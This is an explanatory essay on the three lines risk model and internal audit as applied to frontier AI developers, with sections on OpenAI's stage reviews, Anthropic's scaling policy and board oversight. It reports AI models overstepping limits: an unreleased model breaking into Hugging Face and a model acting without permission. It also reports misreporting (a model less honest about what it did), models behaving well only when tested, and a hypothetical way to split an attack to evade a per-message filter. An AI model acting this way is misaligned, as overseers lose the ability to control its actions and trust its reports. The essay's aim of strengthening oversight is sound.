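# Internal audit and the three lines of defence model for AI developers

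## What the three lines model and internal audit are

The three lines model divides the work of managing risk inside an organisation. The first line consists of the people who run the business, who are responsible for the risks their work creates. The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance and similar fields, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line but are still part of management. Internal audit is the third line. It is outside management, examines the work of the other two lines and reports to the board of directors. Banks widely adopted the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, usually under its older name, the "three lines of defence".

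The three lines model addresses a coordination problem. In a restaurant chain trying to prevent food poisoning, kitchen managers handle the food, a food-safety team writes the rules, a quality team visits the kitchens, and the legal department follows hygiene law. All of them share responsibility for keeping the fridges cold. If the food-safety and quality teams each assume the other reads the temperature logs, nobody reads them. Two teams may also be asking the same supplier for the same certificate.

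The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, published *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* in 2013. It describes how some work is missed and some is duplicated as organisations spread risk work over more departments. At worst, the IIA wrote, the teams are left with "an ongoing debate about whose job it is". Companies already had frameworks for identifying their risks, but the IIA thought these lacked guidance on who should do which part of the work.

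### Who delegates and who reports

The IIA set out the current version of the model in a 2020 paper, *The IIA's Three Lines Model*. The model's four actors are the governing body, management, internal audit, and external assurance providers, which are outside assessors such as accounting firms and regulators.

A company's governing body is its board of directors. The board answers to shareholders and other stakeholders for the whole organisation, and it decides how much risk the organisation is willing to take. It gives management responsibility for reaching the organisation's goals, along with the money and people to do so. Separately, it sets up internal audit to find out how well management is handling that responsibility. Most boards oversee internal audit through an audit committee, a small group of directors who also deal with the company's accounts.

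Management includes both the first and second lines. In the restaurant chain, the first line is the chefs and kitchen managers, along with the staff who hire people and maintain the buildings. Some practitioners count these support staff as second line, but the IIA puts them in the first. The food-safety team is second line. It supplies expertise, tests and monitors what the kitchens do, and objects when they do it badly. The kitchens remain responsible for the risk, so a kitchen manager whose fridge is too warm is still responsible for the problem even if food-safety specialists have inspected the kitchen. Both lines report to the board on results and risk.

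A company can give its second line considerable independence from the business. The chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and the law often requires a similar arrangement in regulated financial firms. The IIA nevertheless holds that second-line teams are "never fully independent from management", because their advice and objections feed into management's decisions.

The head of internal audit, the chief audit executive, answers primarily to the board, which also approves the audit plan (the list of audits for the coming period). Internal audit gives advice, but what distinguishes it is that it provides assurance, an evidence-backed statement about whether risk management and controls are effective. To keep that statement credible, auditors make no management decisions and do not assess work they were recently responsible for. If the chief audit executive has been running the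 compliance programme, the board has to ask a qualified third party to examine it. Auditors and managers still talk constantly, because auditors need to know what the business is doing and only management can fix the problems the auditors find.

Outside assessors are separate from this chain of delegation and provide additional assurance when a law or regulator requires it or when the board or management wants another opinion.

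A board can get reports about the same fridge from four sources. The kitchen managers know the most about it and have the strongest reason to report good news. The food-safety team sees many kitchens but reports to the same chief executive as the managers. Internal audit sees less of the daily work and has less at stake in the answer, and an outside inspector usually sees even less. The IIA ranks internal audit's assurance above that of the first two lines for objectivity. The IIA is the auditors' own association, so its ranking deserves some caution, but the argument for it rests on whom auditors answer to rather than on their character.

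### Where the model came from

It is unclear who invented the three lines model. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, collects theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control, and dates its development to the late 1990s or early 2000s. In 1999 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which national bank supervisors agree common standards, suggested a similar approach to overseeing risk. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, either in a report by the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, or in a paper by Roman Kräussl.

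The practice seems to be older than the regulator's report. According to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an article by Protecht, which sells risk management software, the Financial Services Authority noted that many firms had already adopted a "three lines of defence" approach. That would fit a model that developed inside financial firms and was officially described later.

Widespread failures of risk management helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Supervisors responded by paying closer attention to chief risk officers and boards' risk committees. They also began to recommend the three lines model, although it had not prevented the crisis. Schuett cites recommendations by the Basel Committee in 2012 and later by the European Banking Authority, and reports that many risk professionals first heard of the model in these years. The Basel Committee referred to it again in its 2015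 principles for the governance of banks.

The version of the model that most people learned comes from the IIA's 2013 paper. The IIA adapted it from a diagram that two European associations, one of risk managers and one of internal auditors, published in 2010 in guidance on an EU company law directive. In the IIA's version, the board and senior management are above the three lines, which serve them. External auditors and regulators are to the side, and the IIA suggested that they could count as additional lines of defence.

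### What changed in 2020 and in 2026

By the end of the 2010s the IIA wanted to revise its model. The Accounting Today article *IIA proposes update to Three Lines of Defense audit model* listed the faults of the 2013 version: it stressed defence and neglected opportunity, its requirements were rigid, and it could encourage departments to work in isolation.

The most visible change was that the IIA dropped "defence" from the name. When it announced the new version, it explained that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about protecting oneself (IIA, 2020).

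The IIA also made more substantial changes. It moved senior management from above the lines to inside the model, so the first and second lines are now both management roles. The 2013 diagram could be read to mean that top executives received reports about risk without managing any themselves. The IIA also gave the board explicit duties. It conceded that the board is logically a line of its own, but left it unnumbered to avoid confusion.

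In 2020 the IIA also redefined the lines as roles, so one team or even one person may hold both a first-line and a second-line role. In 2013 it had written that risk management is normally strongest with three separate and clearly identified lines, and that lines should be combined only in exceptional cases, especially in small organisations. Despite their numbering, all three lines work at the same time. The IIA still kept internal audit firmly separate from management.

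The IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a new statement on the three lines model on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. The new statement is addressed primarily to boards, and it repeats that a chief audit executive who takes on second-line work needs safeguards for the audit team's independence. In *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary for clients of the accounting firm CRI, Mims (2026) finds that the core structure is unchanged but that the new statement says more about accountability, independence and coordination. The IIA now also encourages "integrated assurance", in which the lines plan and report together. It presents this as a more mature form of coordination and, in a passage quoted in its newsletter *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), says that the model does not require it.

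Protecht also sees no material difference from 2020, but is warier of the direction. Its head of risk research points out that the July statement and a companion statement on enterprise risk management (the coordinated handling of risk across a whole organisation) came from the auditors' side. An unkind reading is that they extend internal audit into work that second-line risk teams commonly do. Protecht sells software to such teams, so it also has an interest here. The worry is still fair, because auditors who help to run a risk process find it harder to judge.

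### How widely organisations use it

The most frequently cited figure is that 75% of organisations follow the model. It comes from a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries. Schuett gives the 75% alongside that total and notes that it leaves out people who did not know the model. Huibers (2015), in *Combined Assurance*, gives the actual base as the 9,093 people who answered the question and knew the model. Of all 11,255 people who answered, 20% had never heard of the model, as had 25% of those in North America, home to several of the largest AI developers.

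The 75% also combines three different answers. Of those who knew the model, 56% said their organisation followed it with internal audit as the third line, 13% said it followed the model but the distinction between the second and third lines was unclear, and 6% said internal audit served as the second line. Among all respondents, including those who had never heard of the model, roughly 60% worked somewhere that followed it in some form, but only about 45% worked somewhere with internal audit clearly as the third line.

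In *Coordination Challenges in Implementing the Three Lines of Defense Model*, Bantleon, d'Arcy and colleagues (2021) later surveyed a narrower group, 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and found higher rates of adoption. According to Schuett, 88% of the executives had implemented the model, as had 96% of those at financial institutions.

The most recent figures come from the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise* (March 2026), which reports on an autumn 2025 survey of internal audit and risk professionals. Of 3,235 respondents, 72% said their organisation used the model to define the roles of the second and third lines. In the same survey, 32% said their head of internal audit also oversaw or had duties in at least one second-line function, most often enterprise risk management. This overlap blurs the boundary between the second and third lines, which is the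 most important one in the model.

All three surveys reached mainly people who work in internal audit, so they largely missed companies that have no internal audit. Schuett concludes from the first two that most listed companies have implemented the model, but such samples can't support a claim that broad. The surveys also covered few companies that resemble AI developers. In the 2025 survey, 636 respondents came from banks and 127 from technology firms. The safest conclusion is that the three lines are normal in finance and common wherever internal auditors work.

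### Two meanings of "internal audit"

The phrase "internal audit" causes confusion in discussions of AI because it has two meanings, which Schuett (2023) distinguishes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. In corporate governance, it is a technical term for a function, usually a team, that evaluates a company's governance, risk management and controls. This function is independent of senior management and exists to give the board assurance. Elsewhere, including in some research on AI audits, the phrase means any audit that a company's own people carry out, whatever they examine and whoever they report to.

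The difference matters when a company describes its safeguards. Suppose a developer's research team tests a new model for dangerous abilities and reports the results to the executive in charge of the launch. This is an internal audit in the loose sense, but in the three lines model it is first-line work, or second-line work if a separate risk team does it. The board still hasn't heard from anyone independent of management. Third-line auditors would assess whether the testing process is any good and report their findings to the audit committee.

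Writers who use "internal audit" in the loose sense differ even on what counts as internal. Most call an audit external if the auditor does not belong to the organisation, but Schuett notes that others look at whether the two have a contract. On that view METR, a research organisation that has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, would be an internal auditor, although it is not part of either company.

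Internal audit is different from the external audit of accounts, in which an accounting firm such as KPMG or EY examines whether a company has prepared its financial statements according to a recognised accounting standard. Outsiders confuse the two partly because both kinds of auditor deal with the audit committee. The external audit has a narrow scope, so a developer could correctly receive a clean opinion on its accounts in the same month that its security controls failed.

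### Controls, and what it means to say that they work

Auditors spend much of their time on controls. The IIA defines a control broadly, as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to reach its objectives. Examples include a locked door and a rule that two people must sign large payments.

Suppose the restaurant chain requires staff in every kitchen to read the fridge thermometer at opening and closing, log the temperature, and throw the food away if the reading is above 5°C. An auditor can ask two separate questions about this rule.

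One question is whether the rule would work if everybody followed it, which auditors call design effectiveness. That is doubtful here, since a fridge that lost power at midnight and recovered by six in the morning would pass both readings with spoiled chicken inside. Following the rule more carefully would not help, because the fault is in the rule itself.

The other question is operating effectiveness, which means whether people carry out the control and whether it works when they do. An auditor might find that the log shows exactly 4°C twice a day for the whole year, including Christmas Day, when the restaurant was shut, which means someone has been making up readings. Fixing the design fault requires a thermometer that records all night and sounds an alarm, while fixing the made-up readings requires supervision. It makes sense to assess design first, because there is little point in proving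 that staff perform a check that cannot catch the problem.

The auditor then gives the board assurance, which comes in different strengths. Assurance always involves a comparison with established criteria, in this case the chain's own rule and the hygiene law behind it. The IIA distinguishes limited from reasonable assurance, depending on the nature, timing and extent of the auditor's procedures. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview a few kitchen managers, read the procedure and look through some logs, then report finding no sign that the control was failing. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also pick kitchens and dates across the year, compare the logs with the fridges' electronic records, and visit unannounced. The auditor could then state positively that the control had worked over the period. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because the auditor has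 checked only a sample and a fridge can break the day after the visit.

A board that reads only the word "assurance" can easily miss this difference, because auditors may report that they found no problems after either a thorough review or a brief one.

### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

Schuett defines a frontier AI developer as any organisation that develops frontier AI models, which are highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the usual examples. The definition is relative, so a company that stops improving its models can cease to be a frontier developer. A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon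 or break into computer systems. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

A safety framework gives an auditor both controls and criteria. For example, a developer's promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release is a control. As in the restaurant kitchen, the auditor asks whether the tests would reveal a dangerous ability if the model had one, and whether the staff ran them in full on the version that the company released.

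## Who owns risk and who challenges it in an AI company

An auditor can examine how a developer tests its models only if someone is in charge of the tests and someone else questions them. In 2023 Schuett proposed how an AI company could divide those jobs between the first and second lines. At the time, the large technology firms did not mention the three lines model in their filings to the US securities regulator, and the smaller research labs did not appear to use it. Schuett accepts that the case for the model is theoretical, since there is little evidence of how well it works in any industry.

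### Researchers and product managers as the first line

In Schuett's proposal, responsibility in the first line rises through the management structure. At a research lab, it starts with the research lead, a senior researcher in charge of one project. At a large technology company, it starts with the manager of an AI product or, where AI is only one component, with whoever leads the work on that component. Mid-level managers are responsible for a wider area, such as all research on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want). A single executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer, has overall responsibility. A company could split this role between two executives, but Schuett advises against it because it dilutes responsibility.

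The board gives these managers money, staff and a limit on acceptable risk, and the second line gives them policies and advice. Their job is to find risks, estimate them and reduce them. To find risks, they might go through published lists of AI harms, read records of past incidents or work through scenarios. They typically estimate likelihood and severity using model evaluations, which test what a model can do, and checks of the company's safeguards. To reduce a risk, they might retrain the model, tighten security to prevent its theft, or let customers use it only through the company's own servers. They also have to keep the work within the law.

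The first line builds the model and also produces the records that everyone else relies on. The risk register lists each known risk and its status, and the system card describes a model's abilities, testing and safeguards. Schuett wants the first line to discuss these records with the board continuously, comparing what managers expected with what happened.

The main weakness of the first line is its incentives. Critics of the three lines model in banking, whose work Schuett reviews, found that people who had to choose between making profits and reducing risks usually had reason to choose profits. Launch dates can have the same effect at an AI developer. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, Robinson thinks that OpenAI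 moves from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care, and he blames the culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is one former employee's judgement, but it points to a limit of Schuett's proposal, which is that a company can settle who is responsible for a risk and still give that person no time to deal with it.

### Risk, legal and compliance teams as the second line

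The second line receives the first line's plans, test results and risk register. It helps with work that needs specialist knowledge, such as complying with the EU's AI Act, testing for dangerous abilities or setting a fairness threshold. It writes policies, templates and advice, provides training, and objects when the first line's work is poor.

Schuett distinguishes two faults the second line should look for in risk management. Risk management is ineffective if it misses its objective, for example because a risk stays above the acceptable level. It is inadequate if the company could have achieved the same result with fewer resources. The second line might track the number of risks teams have identified, the number of incidents that have occurred and the share of staff who have had training. These figures are easy to collect but need careful interpretation, because a team may report no incidents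 either because its product is safe or because it isn't looking for them.

The risk management team and the legal and compliance team usually do this work. A chief risk officer leads the risk management team and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The legal and compliance team has its own head. The chief risk officer is accountable for the process of managing risk, not for the risk from a particular model.

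In 2023 most large technology companies already had a risk team, but it dealt mainly with risks to the company, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. Schuett suggests widening that team's job to cover harm to society. A separate AI risk team could leave staff unsure which team was responsible. Most research labs had no risk team, though OpenAI had just set up a Preparedness team. A lab without a risk team could create one or give the work to a few people in other teams.

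The second line can fail because it grows too close to the people it should challenge and comes to share their appetite for risk. It may also lack the skill to challenge them, or see only what they choose to show it. This skill shortage is likely to be worse at an AI developer than at a bank, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work on building them.

### Lawyers who decide and safety researchers who build

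According to Schuett, a legal team is second line if it only supports others, for example by writing legal opinions, and first line if it is responsible for making sure that the company complies.

OpenAI's lawyers do both first-line and second-line work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The legal team runs the process for updating the framework and determines which updates it needs, which is first-line work by Schuett's test. OpenAI also relies on legal and compliance reviews to check that its risk teams follow the framework, which is second-line work. The lawyers may therefore check whether colleagues meet a standard they helped to set. The IIA has allowed one team to hold both roles since 2020, but somebody else then has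 to assess whether the standard is adequate. At OpenAI, material changes to the framework go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

Safety researchers are harder to place. Schuett notes that technical safety, ethics and governance teams could take on second-line duties, but rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A company could run workshops to change that. On balance, Schuett would avoid giving them these duties. Schuett's sample organisation chart puts the head of alignment, who leads research on making models behave as intended, in the first line.

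Suppose a safety team trains a model to refuse questions about making biological weapons. Building this safeguard is first-line work. If the team also measures how often the model fails to refuse, and tells executives whether that rate is low enough, it is judging its own work. But taking the team off testing entirely would waste what it knows about the model's weak points. It would be better for the team to test first and give all its findings to people who report to a different manager. Those people would then set the acceptable failure rate and try to break the safeguard themselves.

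### Three company roles

Three developers have created posts or committees that resemble a second line, and in each case the role overlaps with the first.

Anthropic's closest equivalent to an executive risk officer is its Responsible Scaling Officer. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces the commitment to appoint one from the first version of the company's safety framework in 2023 through version 2.2. In the 2025 text of that framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to maintain the position. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers and found that only Anthropic described anything like an executive risk officer in detail.

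Managing a policy that limits what researchers may train and release is second-line work. In 2024, however, Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Schuett's scheme places the chief scientific officer at the top of the first line, so Kaplan was responsible for both the research and the policy meant to restrain it. An officer who also approves releases would be making first-line decisions, regardless of job title.

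Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, including a substantially different version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Some of the changes give people outside management more power to challenge it. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic also gave the trust power to approve the company's choice of reviewers and promised it regular briefings.

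OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fits the second line better on paper. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes it as an internal group of leaders from different parts of the business. The group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then judges the remaining risk. The group only advises, so it passes Schuett's test. Its weak point is its membership, since leaders from across the company may include people who run the teams under review.

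The group's position is also less settled than it was in 2025. In the May 2026 framework, OpenAI says its justification for accepting a risk draws on the group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". In the section on responsibility for risk management, OpenAI names two legal entities and the board of one of them, and leaves the rest to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August.

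G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, still describes on its website a Frontier AI Governance Board that oversees safety protocols, compliance and incident response. This is a committee, not a board of directors. According to Aletihad, its leaders include Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer. Overseeing compliance is second-line work, but Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, a G42 company. Intelligent CIO Middle East reported that G42 built its suite of safety tests there. Someone who oversees safety while running the business that builds the tests has the same conflict as a safety team that judges its own safeguards.

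### OpenAI's stage reviews

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI changed its safety process afterwards, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the new process. A model goes through three stages and needs a safety review before moving from one to the next.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), with no live internet access during frontier training. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In external deployment, OpenAI makes the model available to customers. OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring at first, and more on the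 model's own good behaviour as its access grows. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and reach.

Under the three lines model, the first line should present the evidence at such a review and the second line should challenge it. OpenAI says little about who the reviewers are. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees them. In 2025 OpenAI had written, without the "may", that the group reviews the reports. The change could be loose drafting, but it leaves open whether every model goes to the group.

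OpenAI gave more detail in September, in guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. It wants each training run to have a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risk is acceptable, although OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration. The financial journalist 卜 describes the steps in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the safety case is written, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The leaders in charge of the run answer for its safety in their performance reviews, which partly corrects the first line's incentives.

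*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI has started to enforce part of them. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case.

The reviewers did not write the safety case, but they are not independent of the part of the company that builds the models. Two of the three leaders with a veto are in research. The third, the head of safety, has had a boss in research since July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026, citing Wired). To veto a training run, the head of safety may therefore have to overrule the person who decides on their promotion.

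Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, justified the change by saying that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is reasonable, because reviewers who first see a model a week before launch can do little except delay it. But a company can bring safety staff in early and still have them report to someone outside research. OpenAI also has a head of preparedness, hired in 2026 to deal with severe risks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. That job sounds closer to Schuett's chief risk officer, but it is not among the listed veto holders.

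Reviewers within a company's research staff have stopped at least one launch. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This was a fairly easy case, since the previous model was less than a month old and chief executive Sam Altman said the new one would not have been good for users. A better test of the reviewers would be a model that customers badly wanted and that only the safety staff thought too dangerous.

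### One release through both lines

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that writes software. The company's safety framework requires a test of whether the model would help someone break into computer systems. The evaluation team sends 200 harmful requests, each in a separate conversation, and a filter that reads every message blocks 196 of them. The research lead judges the remaining risk acceptable, enters it in the risk register and passes the model to the product manager with a draft system card.

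Two weeks before launch, the product team adds a feature customers have been asking for, which lets the model work unattended for three days and remember what it did the day before. The filter still checks one message at a time, so a criminal could divide a break-in into forty small jobs that each look like routine maintenance, and the filter would let them all through.

Nobody tests for this, because the evaluation team regards features as the product team's business, and the product team knows that the model has passed its hacking test. The chief technology officer, who approves the launch, then sees the risk rated "acceptable", even though the evaluation team measured it on a different product.

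The second line has a chance to catch the problem. A risk manager receives the register, the test report and the launch plan, and notices that the tests covered single conversations while the product runs for three days. The register has no entry for misuse spread over a long job. The risk manager asks the chief technology officer who owns that risk. The product manager does, because the new feature creates it, and the evaluation team has to supply a test. A company lawyer advises that the system card should mention the feature. The lawyer is in the second line because the chief technology officer decides what to do with the advice.

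The evaluation team stages 30 break-ins, each divided into small jobs, and the filter misses 11. The product manager has engineers build a monitor that reads the whole job. In a second round the monitor misses one. The chief technology officer accepts that risk and launches ten days late. The risk manager argues in a report to the chief executive and the board's risk committee that one is still too many.

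The company would have found the problem sooner if ownership had been clearer. It could have required one named owner for each risk of the finished product, and a new signature whenever the model's tools, memory or running time changed. The product manager would then have had to open an entry in the register on the day the team added the feature, and the risk manager could have checked it.

OpenAI had a similar problem with its tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before letting some staff use the model again. An owner for the risks of long tasks would have had reason to ask for such tests earlier, though the gap in testing doesn't necessarily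 mean that nobody owned those risks.

Nobody knows how often unclear ownership causes harm. Schuett finds it plausible that it led to some of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, but no public data settle the question. A risk can also go unmanaged when its owner is clear. If the product manager has only two days to spare and nobody on the team knows how attackers divide up a job, the filter will still miss the break-in, even though the register shows a named owner and a signature.

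## What makes internal audit independent, and why AI boards might need it

A signature in the risk register shows a director who accepted a risk, but not whether that person had the time or knowledge to judge it. Internal auditors can find out by reading the test results and talking to the people who ran the tests. Independence rules exist so that auditors can report what they find even if it embarrasses the executive who signed, who may have a say in the auditors' budget and pay.

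### How the rules protect auditors

The main rules are in the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). They start with a charter, which the chief audit executive drafts and the board approves. It sets out the scope of the auditors' work, their place in the organisation and whom they report to. For example, the head of research at an AI developer might object to giving auditors the full records of a hacking test, on the grounds that model evaluations are a scientific matter outside the auditors' job. If the charter covers every activity in the company, the head of research has to take that objection to the board. Without a charter, the auditors first have to establish that their job includes model evaluations.

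The board should also work with management to give auditors unrestricted access to data, records, staff and premises. The Institute of Internal Auditors also counts slow answers as interference, because an executive can use them to obstruct an audit without refusing a request. Delay would be a particularly effective obstruction at an AI developer, where a test log that arrives a month late may be for a model the company has already replaced.

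The board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, so management cannot fire the auditor without the board's approval. The board has less control over pay, since under the standards it only gives management its views on the chief audit executive's pay and performance. Practice varies. In a worldwide survey in 2015, the IIA Research Foundation found that a board or board committee had the final say on appointing 65% of chief audit executives. In North America, management formally evaluated 61% of chief audit executives there, although audit committees often reviewed the result.

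How a company calculates an auditor's pay can matter as much as who decides it. An auditor whose bonus grows with the revenue of the unit they review has a reason to overlook its faults, and one who earns more for each finding has a reason to report trivial problems. The Institute of Internal Auditors warns against both arrangements.

Directors should meet the chief audit executive without other executives present at least once a year, preferably every quarter. If a dispute with management over an audit's scope or findings may prevent the auditors from doing their work, the chief audit executive must give the board the facts. The directors then decide whether to step in.

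Internal auditors may not assess anything they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. This is awkward for AI developers because the obvious recruits are people who have built model evaluations. A researcher who moves from the evaluation team to internal audit in March could not give assurance on that team's tests until the following March. If the company is still using tests the researcher designed, the conflict will continue after the 12 months have passed.

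The weakness of this arrangement is that a professional body for auditors has no power over boards. An early draft of the standards gave directors specified responsibilities. According to *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024*, a guide by the accounting firm BDO, the final version replaced these with "essential conditions" because internal auditors cannot control what a board does. If the board or management rejects a condition, the chief audit executive must explain the consequences and may have to record that the audit team cannot meet the standards. An outside reviewer must assess the team at least every five years and can read that record.

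### Reporting to the board and to the chief executive

Chief audit executives usually have two bosses. They report *functionally* to the board, which approves the audit plan and budget and receives the findings. They often report *administratively* to an executive, who handles matters such as expenses and personnel procedures. The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends the chief executive for the second role, since auditors need enough standing to challenge senior people.

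An internal auditor who reports to a lower-ranking executive can have a conflict of interest. The Institute gives the example of a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which the same officer runs. The equivalent at an AI developer would be an auditor who reports to the chief technology officer and examines the evaluations that officer uses to approve launches.

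Even with the chief executive in this role, someone in management handles the auditors' travel claims and vacancies. That executive can influence the audits without altering a finding, for example by filling a vacancy so slowly that a difficult audit is left off next year's plan. The board should therefore approve the budget itself and ask what the auditors had to leave out.

### Directors who depend on executives

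Schuett bases the case for internal audit at AI developers on a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and may want something different. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but executives do the work and hold the information. Most directors are part-time and learn about the company largely from those executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Directors may therefore not know when to use their power to replace the chief executive.

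Internal audit gives the board a second source of information about risk. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive reports how far to trust that account. In the example of the coding model, a chief risk officer might tell the board that the filter stops 98% of attacks. An auditor might add that this figure was measured on single conversations, not three-day jobs. The directors still wouldn't know the true rate, but they would know not to rely on the 98% figure.

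This argument applies to any large company. Schuett thinks frontier AI developers especially need internal audit because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even after release, and because methods for assessing the risks are less developed than in aviation or nuclear power. Some of those methods will probably prove faulty.

The same immaturity makes the auditors' job harder, as Schuett acknowledges. Frontier AI has few accepted standards to audit against. Auditors can establish fairly reliably whether a developer has kept its own promises, but they will find it much harder to judge whether those promises were good enough.

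### Finding practices that do not work

Schuett would have auditors look first at model evaluations. A developer may never test for a particular ability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and learn from industry bodies which tests other developers run. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use, so auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would help executives judge how much weight to give test results. Researchers who want to release a model may play down worrying results, so auditors could attend the discussions and challenge the researchers. A model may also behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested, and auditors with enough technical skill could run experiments to check for this.

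Some of these jobs would make auditors less independent. Challenging the research team's reading of a result is second-line work, and running deception experiments is close to first-line work. Auditors who join every argument about a model's results will later have to assess a process they took part in. They could more safely ask whether anybody challenged the results, whether that person had the standing to be heard, and what happened next.

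Checking compliance with a safety framework suits internal audit better. At the time of Schuett's article, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed the companies to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause is extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company is merely ticking boxes. This requires no new science; if a framework requires a test before release, for example, an auditor can compare the test and release dates.

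Security is another promising area, since recognised standards already exist for it. Auditors could check whether the company follows them, and could hire an outside team to try to break in. Schuett cites a RAND report that found developers unable to defend themselves against the most advanced attackers. An auditor could not fix this weakness, but could make sure the board knew about it.

### The OpenAI board crisis

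The second benefit Schuett claims is that internal audit can keep the board better informed. One relevant case is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. After protests from staff and the public, Altman returned within days and several directors left the board. The directors had reportedly felt that Altman withheld important information from them and even lied. Schuett cautions that many details were not public, and finds it hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed.

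How much internal auditors could have helped the directors depends on what the directors thought they were missing. If they doubted an executive's account of a safety review, auditors could have compared it with the company's records and reported to them without going through Altman. The findings might have cleared Altman or given the board a specific failing to raise months earlier. But if the dispute was over what Altman had told individual directors in private, there would have been no records to check, and auditors have no special skill in judging whether a chief executive is candid.

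Internal audit also could not have made the board more powerful. The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman and used it, but they could not make the dismissal last. A documented finding might have helped them explain their decision. It would also have put the auditors at risk, because a chief audit executive who had supplied evidence against Altman in November could have been reporting administratively to him in December, under different directors.

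The crisis is therefore evidence that poor information flow between a board and its chief executive can have enormous consequences, but it does not show that internal audit would have prevented it. Directors also had more to decide soon afterwards, when OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, under which the new board could overrule senior management. Anthropic's policy at the time required its board to approve changes to the policy. A director who has to vote on whether a model is safe enough has good reason to want information that did not come from the people asking for approval.

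### Whistleblowers

The third benefit in Schuett's article is that employees who see something wrong can report it to internal audit. For example, an engineer might become convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. Internal audit is independent of the research lead's bosses and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer would not have to give dangerous technical details to an outsider.

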